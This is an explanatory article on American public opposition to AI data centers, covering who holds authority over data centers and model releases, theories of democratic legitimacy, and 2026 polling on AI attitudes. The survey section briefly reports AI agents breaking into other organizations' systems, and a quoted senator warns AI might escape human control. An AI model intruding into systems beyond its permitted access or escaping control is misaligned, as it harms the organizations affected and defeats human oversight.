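# Public opposition to AI and data centers, and the case for wider decision-making about AI

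## Who decides about AI, and how data centers became a public issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that usually requires human intelligence, such as writing, programming, answering questions or recognizing images. Many people in the United States are wary of it, and since about 2025 much of their opposition has focused on data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Residents have filled town meetings, and local governments have rejected projects. Some writers, campaigners and politicians argue more broadly that AI is too consequential for a few companies to decide its course, and that the public should have a part in governing it. In the United States, many public bodies currently have authority over data centers, but AI companies hold nearly all of the authority over the AI systems themselves.

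### What the developers decide

An AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data how to produce text, images or actions on a computer. The computation through which it learns is called training. Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Economist, in *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?*, ranks five people from these companies as the most important in AI: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

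Few companies matter in AI development, though exactly how few is hard to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from a Stanford University institute, gives a good idea, using a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. Companies made 87 of the 95 models listed for 2025 (91.6%), and universities working alone made one. OpenAI had 19 entries, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, which together make up 44% of the list. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or citations, and the list extends well beyond the most advanced models. A company's number of entries also doesn't show how advanced its models are. Anthropic, for example, had only seven. The United States produced 50 of the models and China 30, so even a perfect American procedure for deciding about AI would not cover a large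 part of the field.

Executives at frontier AI developers decide how large a model will be, what data it will learn from, and which abilities they want it to have. They also decide when to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards, and how fast to build the computing capacity for the next one. They must follow ordinary laws, such as those on fraud and copyright, and investors and customers have some influence, but the central decisions are private. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it judged the threat to cybersecurity too great, as the newsletter Binary Breakaway recounts in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. Many people would call that responsible, but the decision was Anthropic's alone, and it could have released the model without any federal agency's approval.

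Outsiders often lack the facts they need to contest such choices. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, according to Stanford HAI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the model size, amount of training data or training time for several of the largest models.

The federal government evaluates some models before their public release, by agreement with the developers. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal testing body, signed agreements to do this with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. On June 2, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the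 National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to determine which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose whether to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading these provisions as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" on the development or release of new models.

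The public's view of this process is also limited. In August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release, and only the companies that might choose to take part would know the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Six companies made further voluntary commitments in the White House Accord of September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Outside auditors are a real addition, but the companies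 do the hiring.

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act sets binding rules, which for the most powerful models include duties to test for safety and report incidents. CGTN (2026), the international channel of Chinese state television, noted these rules in its coverage of the American order. It also quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety. He welcomed the order as a step but wanted the government to have the power to block the release of systems that endanger national security, a power that section 3(c) withholds.

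### What a data center is, and why there are so many more

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses large computer systems for storing, processing and transmitting data. Data centers predate the present wave of AI, and email, online banking and video streaming all depend on them, but newer ones are larger. Engineers measure their size by the electric power they draw, in megawatts (millions of watts). According to *Artificial intelligence*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), traditional data centers draw 10 to 25 megawatts, while the "hyperscale" ones that serve AI draw more than 100, about as much as 100,000 households use. The largest one under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households.

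*Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes a proposed site in Pennsylvania the size of a small town. The proposal, Project Bolt, has 18 buildings on 700 acres and an expected cost of $15 billion. Cooling the computers can take 38% to 40% of a data center's electricity, and the center's demand for electricity hardly varies between day and night. Data centers used about 4.4% of the electricity consumed in the United States in 2023. A Department of Energy study that the briefing cites projected that this share would rise to between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

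AI raises the demand for data centers in two ways. Training a leading model keeps a very large number of chips busy at once, often for months. The most demanding training runs in Stanford's data, such as those for xAI's Grok 3, drew more than 100 megawatts, as much as an entire hyperscale center. The finished model then has to run every time somebody uses it. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and a simple text question now takes very little, but use has grown faster than the savings. The main providers reported three times as many active users as a year before, and newer uses, such as making video or having a model work through a long task on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than plain text. The electricity demand of all data centers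 worldwide rose 17% in 2025, and that of AI-focused ones rose 50%.

Construction has followed, and the capacity of data centers designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months, according to satellite tracking by the IEA. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and natural gas production. Counts of the buildings are less precise. The United States has 5,427 data centers according to Stanford's report, over ten times as many as any other country, but a little over 4,200 according to an industry tracker that the Congressional Research Service cites. Both totals include everything from modest server buildings to 700-acre campuses, and many of the centers do little or no AI work.

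### Which public bodies decide about data centers

No federal law specifically governs the construction of data centers. Zoning, the local rules on how owners may use their land, applies to them almost everywhere, and states such as Virginia, Texas and Illinois generally leave it to municipalities, according to a legal overview on Mondaq. Data centers also need other permits. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a handout by legislative staff, sets out the whole sequence under the heading "No single agency approves a data center". The table below follows Utah's rules for the local and state decisions; other states differ in the details. The last row adds the release of an AI model for comparison.

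| Decision | Who makes it | What a resident can do |
|---|---|---|
| New zoning for the site | City or county government | Speak at a public hearing; vote in local elections |
| Building permit where the zoning already fits | City or county, by applying existing standards | Generally no hearing |
| Air pollution, for example from backup generators | State air-quality agency | Comment for at least 30 days; request a hearing |
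| New or changed water rights | State water agency | Protest within 20 days |
| Certain electricity contracts for very large users | State utility commission | Follow a public case file; no comment period for the single project |
| Taxes, statewide rules or a pause | State legislature | Vote in state elections; lobby legislators |
| Release of an AI model | The developer | No formal part |

A state's utility commission oversees electricity companies and what they charge. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Federal Power Act gives states authority over retail sales of electricity, local distribution and the duty of utilities to serve customers in their area. So when residents worry that their bills will go toward a data center's power lines, the state commission usually handles the matter rather than the town council.

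Federal agencies have a limited role in deciding where data centers are built. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity and transmission between states but has almost no say over where anyone builds, according to JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections*. A project with its own nuclear plant needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and one on federal land needs approval from the agency that manages the land. The federal government has used these powers mostly to speed up construction. In June 2026, FERC ordered the main regional grid operators to rewrite their rules so that large data centers could connect faster, according to *Federal, State Regulatory Changes Accelerating Power Approvals for Data Center Developers*. Developers still need the right zoning for their sites.

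State legislatures can override much of this. In Utah, a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority applies its own land-use rules within its project areas, in place of the city's or county's. A legislature can also impose a moratorium, a temporary halt on permits or construction while officials work out rules. Two of three such bills in Michigan would together have suspended local and environmental approvals for new data centers, and the utility commission's approval of their electricity contracts, until April 1, 2027, according to S&P Global.

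Residents can influence whether a data center is built by voting for the local officials who decide, but they have no such vote on the release of an AI model. Except in the occasional referendum, they don't vote on the permit itself, and a project that already fits the zoning may need no hearing. Still, pressure from voters can stop a project. In Matthews, North Carolina, developers withdrew one that would have funded half the city's budget after the mayor warned them that the council would unanimously reject it. *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) quotes him as saying that if the council had approved it, "every person that voted for it would no longer be in office". Local decisions aren't always open either. In Hermantown, Minnesota, state, county, city and utility officials knew about a very large project for a year before residents did.

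Local power is also narrow. A council can weigh the noise, water use, traffic and tax revenue of one site. If it refuses, the developer may look for another town, and the refusal does not govern which models the company trains or when it releases them. People who care mainly about jobs or AI safety therefore have a public forum, but their main concern is not formally on its agenda.

The zoning vote has democratic legitimacy, which the model release lacks. A decision is legitimate in this sense when the people it binds have reason to accept it because of how officials reached it, even if they dislike the outcome. Legitimacy depends on the procedure, so a company without it can still decide more wisely than a council that has it. Most products reach the market without a public vote, and few people find that strange, so the case for treating AI differently has to rest on something particular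 about AI. At least one developer accepts part of that case. Daly (2026) points out in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI.

### From welcome to national dispute

For years local governments welcomed data centers, which pay a lot of tax without adding students to local schools. Loudoun County in Virginia, part of the densest cluster of data centers in the world, cut its property taxes by 30% over a decade. Halper, Clement and colleagues report in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers* that most Virginia voters in 2023 said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, but only about a third said so by March 2026. During 2025, disputes spread from places with many data centers to farming towns and suburbs that had none, and residents learned from one another's campaigns.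 In October of that year, Microsoft listed "community opposition" and "local moratoriums" among the operational risks in a securities filing.

Data centers became an issue in national politics in 2026. Maine's legislators passed a measure in April to block new data centers drawing more than 20 megawatts until the fall of 2027, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a nationwide moratorium. By July, *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, treated data centers as the flashpoint of the year's election campaign and the fight over them as a fight about who controls AI. This is partly a claim about salience, or how high an issue ranks among the things voters care about or vote on. A project can be highly salient to people who live across the road from it and barely salient to voters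 two counties away, even if both groups would tell a pollster they oppose it.

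## The argument from public opposition to wider decision-making

Voting down a building and claiming a share in the control of AI are different things, and it takes several steps to get from one to the other. Most people who make the argument state only some of those steps. In full, it has six premises:

1. AI affects nearly everyone, and a few people decide its course.
2. The public is wary of AI, and this wariness is widespread and lasting.
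3. The worries concern real stakes, such as jobs, electricity bills and safety.
4. Opposition to data centers expresses a judgment on AI and its makers, and not only on a building.
5. Decisions of this reach lack legitimacy if the people they affect have no say in them.
6. Workable procedures exist for giving those people a say.

If all six premises hold, the public should have more say in how companies develop and release AI. Later sections test each premise.

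The premise about legitimacy is a moral claim, while surveys, votes and history can provide evidence for or against the other premises. The argument depends mostly on the legitimacy premise, because if it is true at all, it is true of popular technologies too, just as a popular king is still unelected. Public opposition matters mainly because a company could otherwise reply that people have accepted AI by using it. Broad and lasting opposition makes that reply harder to believe. It also suggests that who decides makes a practical difference, because a public with more say would choose differently.

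This reasoning carries over from data centers to AI only if people who object to the buildings also object to the technology. Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania newsroom, warns that the opposition looks like one movement from a distance but is a series of separate fights, and that a town in Virginia may have quite different concerns from one in California.

### What opposition might be a signal of

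Writers often treat the opposition as a signal, but they use the word for at least three different claims, which call for different responses.

One claim is that opponents have noticed harms that developers missed. People who live beside a data center know how loud it is at night, and teachers know what chatbots have done to homework. In *Democracy vs. data centers*, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, extends the idea to investment. She argues that local resistance forces developers to say who will use a facility, whether demand will last, and what happens if revenue falls short. She contrasts this with China, where a state program that began in 2022 moved computing to the western provinces with little resistance, and many of the new facilities now run well below capacity. The comparison is suggestive, but residents worried about noise might not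 have caught any of the causes she lists, which are technical delays over long distances, unsteady wind and solar power, and overgenerous local subsidies.

If opposition is evidence of harm, developers should respond with better risk assessment, by measuring the noise, publishing the water use and checking the demand forecasts. They could do this without giving up any authority, and they would have no reason to act on a complaint that turned out to be mistaken.

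Opposition might instead be evidence that people have not consented. If so, it matters much less whether they have their facts right, just as a patient who refuses an operation for a bad reason has still refused it. Making a data center quieter would not settle the matter either, since the complaint is about who decided. The fitting response is to share authority, so that the people affected, or their representatives, can approve, change or block part of what a company plans. However, protest by some people does not show that the public as a whole withholds consent, and democracies routinely apply laws to people who voted against them.

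Some observers see the same events as a warning of political instability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the backlash the new existential threat to AI, and Jeannie Salo's piece for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is titled *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026). The danger is sometimes physical. Heatmap reported that in April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilor who had voted for a data center the week before. If the aim is to prevent instability, the strength of people's feelings matters more than the quality of their reasons, and anything that calms them will do, whether better public relations or compensation. Salo describes a pledge, brokered by the White House and joined by the Republican governors of Montana, Wyoming and Missouri, that commits developers to pay their share of energy, water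 and grid costs. Residents may benefit a good deal from such a pledge, but it gives them no new power to decide.

Absence of consent can cause instability. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, treats legitimacy partly as what persuades people to refrain from noncompliance, civil disobedience or violent protest. Governments under pressure also mix their responses. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, had championed AI before he issued an order in 2026 that covers energy costs and the environment but also promises municipalities "a greater say", according to Axios. Still, in some cases reducing the harms would not give people a say. If a data center made no noise, generated its own clean power and paid the town handsomely, its risk assessment would be excellent and the protests might stop, but a resident who had complained that nobody asked her would still have that complaint.

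### Who makes the argument, and how they differ

Brookings makes the most general version of the argument. Its commentary calls data centers "the proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself" and compares the present with the early years of social media, when a few companies made rules for everyone in their own interest. Brookings supports US leadership in AI that is accountable to democratic institutions. It proposes no particular procedure, so its case depends mostly on the premises about concentrated power and what the opposition expresses.

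*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, describes two crises of legitimacy. The procedural crisis is that communities lack real influence over decisions that affect them, because companies consult residents and gather information but keep the power. The structural crisis is that a few companies, and even fewer people within them, control systems with worldwide effects. For the local problem, the institute recommends community benefit agreements, which are enforceable contracts between a developer and a locality, but concedes that they work only where the community has bargaining power. For the global problem, it recommends shared safety standards, disclosure of risks before release and independent audits. The institute regards both crises as the same failure of governance, which is open to question because voters can hold a council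 accountable for approving a data center over objections but have no such control over an AI company that releases a model.

Astra Taylor, a writer and organizer, argues that data centers matter because they give ordinary people leverage. In the May 2026 Democracy Now! interview *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, she called them local "chokepoints" where people without money or access to the president can push back. This version of the argument doesn't depend on residents passing judgment on AI. A farmer who objects only to losing well water still slows the industry down, which gives everyone else something to bargain with.

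Taylor was answering Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo. Buck also favors democratic governance of AI and would regulate it as a public utility, but she thinks a moratorium would send the environmental burdens to places with weaker rules and worsen the concentration of wealth. Taylor and Saul Levin replied in The Guardian with "The fight against AI data centers isn't just about tech — it's about democracy". Taylor and Buck disagree partly about tactics, since Taylor doubts that anyone can win democratic control without first having the power to disrupt. They also disagree about AI itself. Taylor thinks democratic control includes the freedom to refuse to have AI in schools or as a boss at work, and she told Democracy Now! that Buck treats its spread as inevitable.

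In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders share Taylor's concern about corporate power. They applaud people for debating data centers and consider many local objections legitimate, but they fear that focusing on the buildings, as Taylor does, obscures the companies' political and financial influence. Zhang's view is closer to Taylor's. Americans have had little influence over how companies train AI or which products they release, and she counts the ability to challenge a data center among their few forms of leverage. She also thinks slower deployment gives workers and institutions time to adapt. Unlike Taylor, she grants that opposition could go too far and leave the country short of computing capacity.

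A harsher essay in The New Republic argues that AI has no real social value and that data centers are the industry's weak point, because people can influence them even when they can't influence the design of the models. This differs from the argument for wider decision-making. Anyone who wants the public to share in decisions has to accept the result even if the public chooses more AI, which isn't required of someone who wants the public involved because it will stop AI.

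Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, places the dispute in a longer history in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026. In Aventine's *The Uncertainty Boom* (2026), she explains that an artificial state is one in which corporations have taken over more and more of the functions of democratic government without the consent of the governed. On the radio she called it "government by machine instead of government by consent" (NSPR, 2026). She describes some of her examples as symbolic, such as Facebook's "supreme court" for deciding which posts to remove and Anthropic's "constitution" for its model Claude. A weightier example is the private ownership of the places where people argue about politics. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, Lepore points to voters of both parties who have removed officials for approving data centers,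 and calls this real democratic deliberation. On her account, the public is already taking part in decisions about AI. Removing an official shows power but does not by itself show deliberation, which also requires people to hear evidence and consider the other side's reasons.

Senator Bernie Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to endorse a national moratorium on data centers. According to E&E News' *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, he said a pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up", and cited jobs and children's development. When Denver announced its own moratorium in February 2026, he accepted local complaints about land, water and electricity but said they were not the only reasons for a pause. His office quoted him as warning that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and might escape human control, and as saying that a "handful" of very rich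 people should not make decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March, would keep a moratorium on AI data centers in place until Congress passed laws on product safety, workers and the effects of data centers. The Senate bill bases very little of its case on public opinion, and its findings cite no survey or local vote. They consist almost entirely of warnings and calls for restraint from executives and scientists, including Sam Altman's 2023 statement that AI needs a global regulatory framework "including democratic governance". Its case therefore rests mainly on the size of the stakes, and would support a pause even if most Americans were indifferent.

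The signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is both a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Under these conditions, scientists could not approve its development without the public. This argument for involving the public does not depend on data centers. The statement does not define buy-in, which could mean a majority in a poll, a referendum or an act of a legislature, and these could easily produce different results.

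The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, cited a poll as evidence that public buy-in was missing. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that only 5% of Americans supported the existing unregulated development of advanced AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95% may include people who are undecided or want only modest rules. In the same poll, a clear majority of 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which is a better measure of support for what the statement asks.

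### Why a company's decision might need public consent

Few people want a public vote on ordinary products, so the argument has to explain why AI is different.

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technical arrangements can settle public questions much as laws do, by fixing who has power and how people live together. For example, the mechanical tomato harvester, developed by university researchers in California, suited large farms and pushed out many small growers and farm workers, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. Winner also thought that some technologies are strongly compatible with particular kinds of authority, or even require them, as an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. It is unclear which description fits AI. If only a few organizations can ever have the resources to train the best models, the public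 can govern AI only by governing those organizations. If this concentration of resources results from choices about subsidies, permits and competition law, governments could also reduce it.

Winner's point makes technology a proper subject for politics but leaves open who should take part. Supporters of wider decision-making can answer with the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all alike must have the approval of all. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its modern form. The principle appeals because, as Warren (2017) argues in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, people who have no say in decisions that matter greatly to them are at the mercy of forces they can hardly influence.

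The principle includes far too many people. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin starts by observing that a democracy must settle who may vote before it can hold any vote. If only the people whom a decision actually affects may vote, then who may vote depends on the outcome, which itself depends on who votes. For example, if a council rejects a data center that would have lowered the water in a farmer's well, the farmer was never affected and so had no right to be heard. Goodin avoids this circularity by counting everyone whom any possible decision could affect. As Fung and Gray summarize his conclusion, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them.

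Dahl had already noticed this implication, recalling a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results mattered so much to them. A critical article, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, agrees with Goodin that only the expansive version is coherent, but points out that this version can no longer draw the boundaries of an electorate, which is what people wanted the principle to do. It also questions why everyone's vote should be equal if the right to vote comes from having interests at stake, when some people have much more at stake than others.

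The case for public involvement in AI can still hold despite this problem if "a say" means something less than a vote. Fung and Gray list weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak at a hearing, membership in a union that bargains, or a legal duty on the decision maker to review how a decision affects others. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a "democratic tripwire", in which serious harm to people who had no influence over a decision is a reason to investigate, though the investigation may find that the real problem lies elsewhere. This version is easy to accept, but it supports much less than the proponents want. A company could meet a duty to review effects by publishing a report and then do as it pleased, and the Institute for Human Rights and Business already complains about something close to this.

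Other theorists defend the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to those whom an authority can command, such as residents bound by a state's laws. This principle would give people a vote on the government that regulates AI companies but no direct claim against the companies, since releasing a model doesn't command anyone. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of this principle and would treat it as part of the all-affected one. Anna Stilz, one of the contributors whom Fung and Gray discuss, objects that being affected is a weak basis for protecting important interests, because people in a minority can have a vote and still lose. Her objection has some force for AI, since someone whom a faulty system has wrongly denied a loan probably needs an enforceable right to a correction more than a vote. Stilz adds that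 churches, universities and corporations may legitimately govern themselves without being democracies.

Another reply is that good results are enough. Scharpf distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy, which his *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) connects with Abraham Lincoln's phrases about government "by the people" and "for the people". Decisions have input legitimacy when they follow from what citizens collectively want, and output legitimacy when they serve citizens' common interests. A developer that cured diseases and avoided disasters might seem to have plenty of output legitimacy. But according to Scharpf's *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats* (2004), both kinds rest on institutions that make those who govern depend, directly or indirectly, on the governed. A central bank can claim output legitimacy because an elected legislature wrote its mandate and could change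 it. AI developers depend mainly on investors and customers, and many of the people their products affect are neither. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) adds "throughput", which is how open, accountable and consultative the process between input and output is. Companies could improve that process considerably without transferring any authority.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to an organization that people are unhappy with. They can stop dealing with it (exit), or they can stay and try to change it (voice). Exit is often enough to discipline an ordinary company, which helps explain why people don't demand a vote on ordinary consumer products. It works only partly with AI. Anyone can cancel a chatbot subscription, but it is much harder to leave a labor market in which employers use AI,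 or an electricity grid that serves data centers. A homeowner can move away from a noisy site, perhaps at a loss. Where exit is this difficult, voice matters more, and a zoning hearing is one of the few places where people have it. Opposition to a data center therefore proves little about people's motives, because they may object to the data center itself, or they may object to AI and have nowhere else to protest.

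### The principle applied to a data center and to a model

Suppose a company wants to build a large data center on the edge of a town. Applying the all-affected principle means working out whom the project could affect, how seriously, and what influence they have. The closest neighbors might live with noise and generator exhaust for decades. They can vote for the council, but they are a small minority of its voters. If a majority decides, the town can collect the tax revenue while the neighbors live with the noise. If everyone affected must agree, a single household can block a project that benefits thousands. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, identifies majority rule and unanimous agreement as the two ways of justifying decisions purely by what people want. The all-affected principle does not determine which to use. Giving more weight to the people with more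 at stake would be a compromise.

Others who may be harmed cannot vote in the town. A family two counties away may pay for the power lines through its electricity bill, and a farm beyond the town line may draw on the same water. The giant complex proposed for Box Elder County, Utah, could raise the state's greenhouse gas emissions by half, according to estimates reported by Democracy Now!, and emissions affect people everywhere. Construction workers, local taxpayers and distant users of the computers also have interests, mostly in favor of building, and a procedure that included only opponents would violate the principle too.

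Even so, the principle can guide decisions here, because the most serious effects fall on people who live near one another and already share governments. The town can decide about noise and land, and state agencies can represent electricity customers and water users, while emissions would need state or national climate rules. In Utah, local governments already decide on zoning, and state agencies decide on water rights and air pollution. For these local effects, following the principle would mostly mean improving existing procedures, such as by giving earlier notice and holding a hearing for neighbors who live just outside the town.

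Now suppose a developer has finished a model that is very good at writing software and finding security flaws, and must decide whether to release it. The developer's customers expect to gain, and can leave if they don't. Employers may want fewer programmers. A hospital that has never bought an AI product may be attacked by people using the model, or may avoid an attack because its own engineers used the model first. None of these effects weakens with distance, and nobody can say before the release who will be harmed most. If everyone the release might affect should have a vote, the electorate is the whole world, and a federal regulator in Washington would represent only about 4% of it.

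It is also unclear whether the public should decide on each release. One more model may change very little if a rival already sells something similar, but ten years of releases could change nearly everyone's working life. It would make more sense for the public to influence the standing rules: which abilities require outside approval, who pays when a model causes harm, and how quickly companies may proceed. People can influence rules like these through representatives without studying every model.

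The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill makes much the same division. Before the moratorium could end, Congress would have to pass laws that let affected communities approve or reject a data center and that require federal approval of AI products before their release. The U.S. Senate text doesn't define which communities count as affected, which is the hardest question in applying the all-affected principle. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. People in those countries would have no vote on the ban, though under the principle they have a claim to be heard.

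## What surveys show about attitudes to AI

Surveys provide most of the evidence on whether public wariness of AI is widespread and lasting. In good American surveys from 2026, the share of people with a positive view of AI ranges from 9% to 42%, mostly because pollsters asked about it in different ways.

### Who answers, and which answers they can give

In a probability sample, the pollster chooses respondents at random from the whole population, for example by calling random phone numbers or writing to random addresses. Members of an opt-in panel sign themselves up, and they can differ from other people in ways that are hard to correct for. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) gives an extreme example. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same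 question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Opt-in polls are more useful for comparing answers within a single poll than for estimating how many people in the country hold a view.

Roser compared five surveys from 2026, all of which used probability samples. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey, but by very different margins. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of 5.8 to 1. In March, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives; 55% said harm and 34% said good, a ratio of 1.6 to 1.

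The negative shares are nearly the same, so almost all of the difference is in the positive answers. Pew offered a third choice, "equally concerned and excited", and 37% took it. Quinnipiac offered no middle choice, so people with mixed feelings had to pick a side or give no opinion.

The other three surveys fit this pattern. Gallup's survey with Bentley University, *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) both offered a middle answer. The Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post offered only "good" and "bad", according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

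| Survey (2026) | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative answers per positive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good to society | 39% | 52% | 9% | 4.3 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Effect on the country over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 2.2 |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% | 1.6 |
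| Ipsos, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | not offered | 42% | 1.4 |

In the three surveys with a middle choice, answers average 12% positive and 43% negative. In the two without one, they average 38% positive and 56% negative. So if pollsters pressed the people in the middle to choose, more of them would probably choose the positive side than the negative. The questions differ in other ways too, so only a survey experiment, in which randomly chosen groups get different versions of a question, could isolate the effect of the middle choice. Still, "Americans dislike AI by more than five to one" and "Americans are somewhat more negative than positive about AI" can both describe the same public.

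### Whether AI is moving too fast

Polls on the speed of AI development vary for similar reasons. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. The share of respondents who said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop ranged from 55% to 77%.

| Poll (2026) | What the pollster asked | Too fast, slow down or stop | About right or current pace | Too slow or speed up |
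|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | What companies should do "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | 14% | 5% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% | 21% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, September | Whether AI technology is developing too fast | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Fox News, January | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 33% | 6% |
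| CBS News/YouGov, September | What companies should do about the speed of research | 55% | 37% | 7% |

The highest and lowest figures come from polls taken about a week apart, and both pollsters asked what companies should do. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and gave a reason to slow down (safety) and an end point (once somebody has evaluated it). CBS gave neither a reason nor an end point. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop altogether, compared with 12% in the CBS poll. The type of sample is unlikely to explain the range, because YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, produced both the 71% and the 55%. Timing may explain some of it, because Fox asked in January, before AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' systems later in the year.

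The share of people who want AI to go faster varies little with the wording of the question and never exceeds 8%. Developers who hope to release more powerful models every few months can therefore point to very little public demand for that speed, although in some polls about a third of the public is content with the present pace.

Different questions within one research project can give different impressions, so it helps to quote a figure with the question that produced it. In January, the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed online panels for a report by the advocacy group Climate Power (2026). It found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast and 69% expected a superintelligent AI to be harmful, yet 44% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% pessimistic. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Washington technology think tank ITIF accused the report of leading with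 the 69% and burying the even split. ITIF called superintelligence "a science-fiction hypothetical", which is too dismissive, since leading companies openly want to build it. It more reasonably objected that Blue Rose had also tested respondents' reactions to a political advertisement claiming that AI would probably eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

### How opinion has changed since 2021

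Pew has asked people six times since 2021 whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI, so its series is the best evidence on whether wariness lasts. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over those months, the share with mixed feelings fell by ten points and the share who were more excited than concerned fell by five.

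A change in Pew's wording cannot explain the jump. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition, but the answers barely changed when it dropped this wording in 2022. The jump came in 2023. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across many countries, with a sudden movement between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change since.

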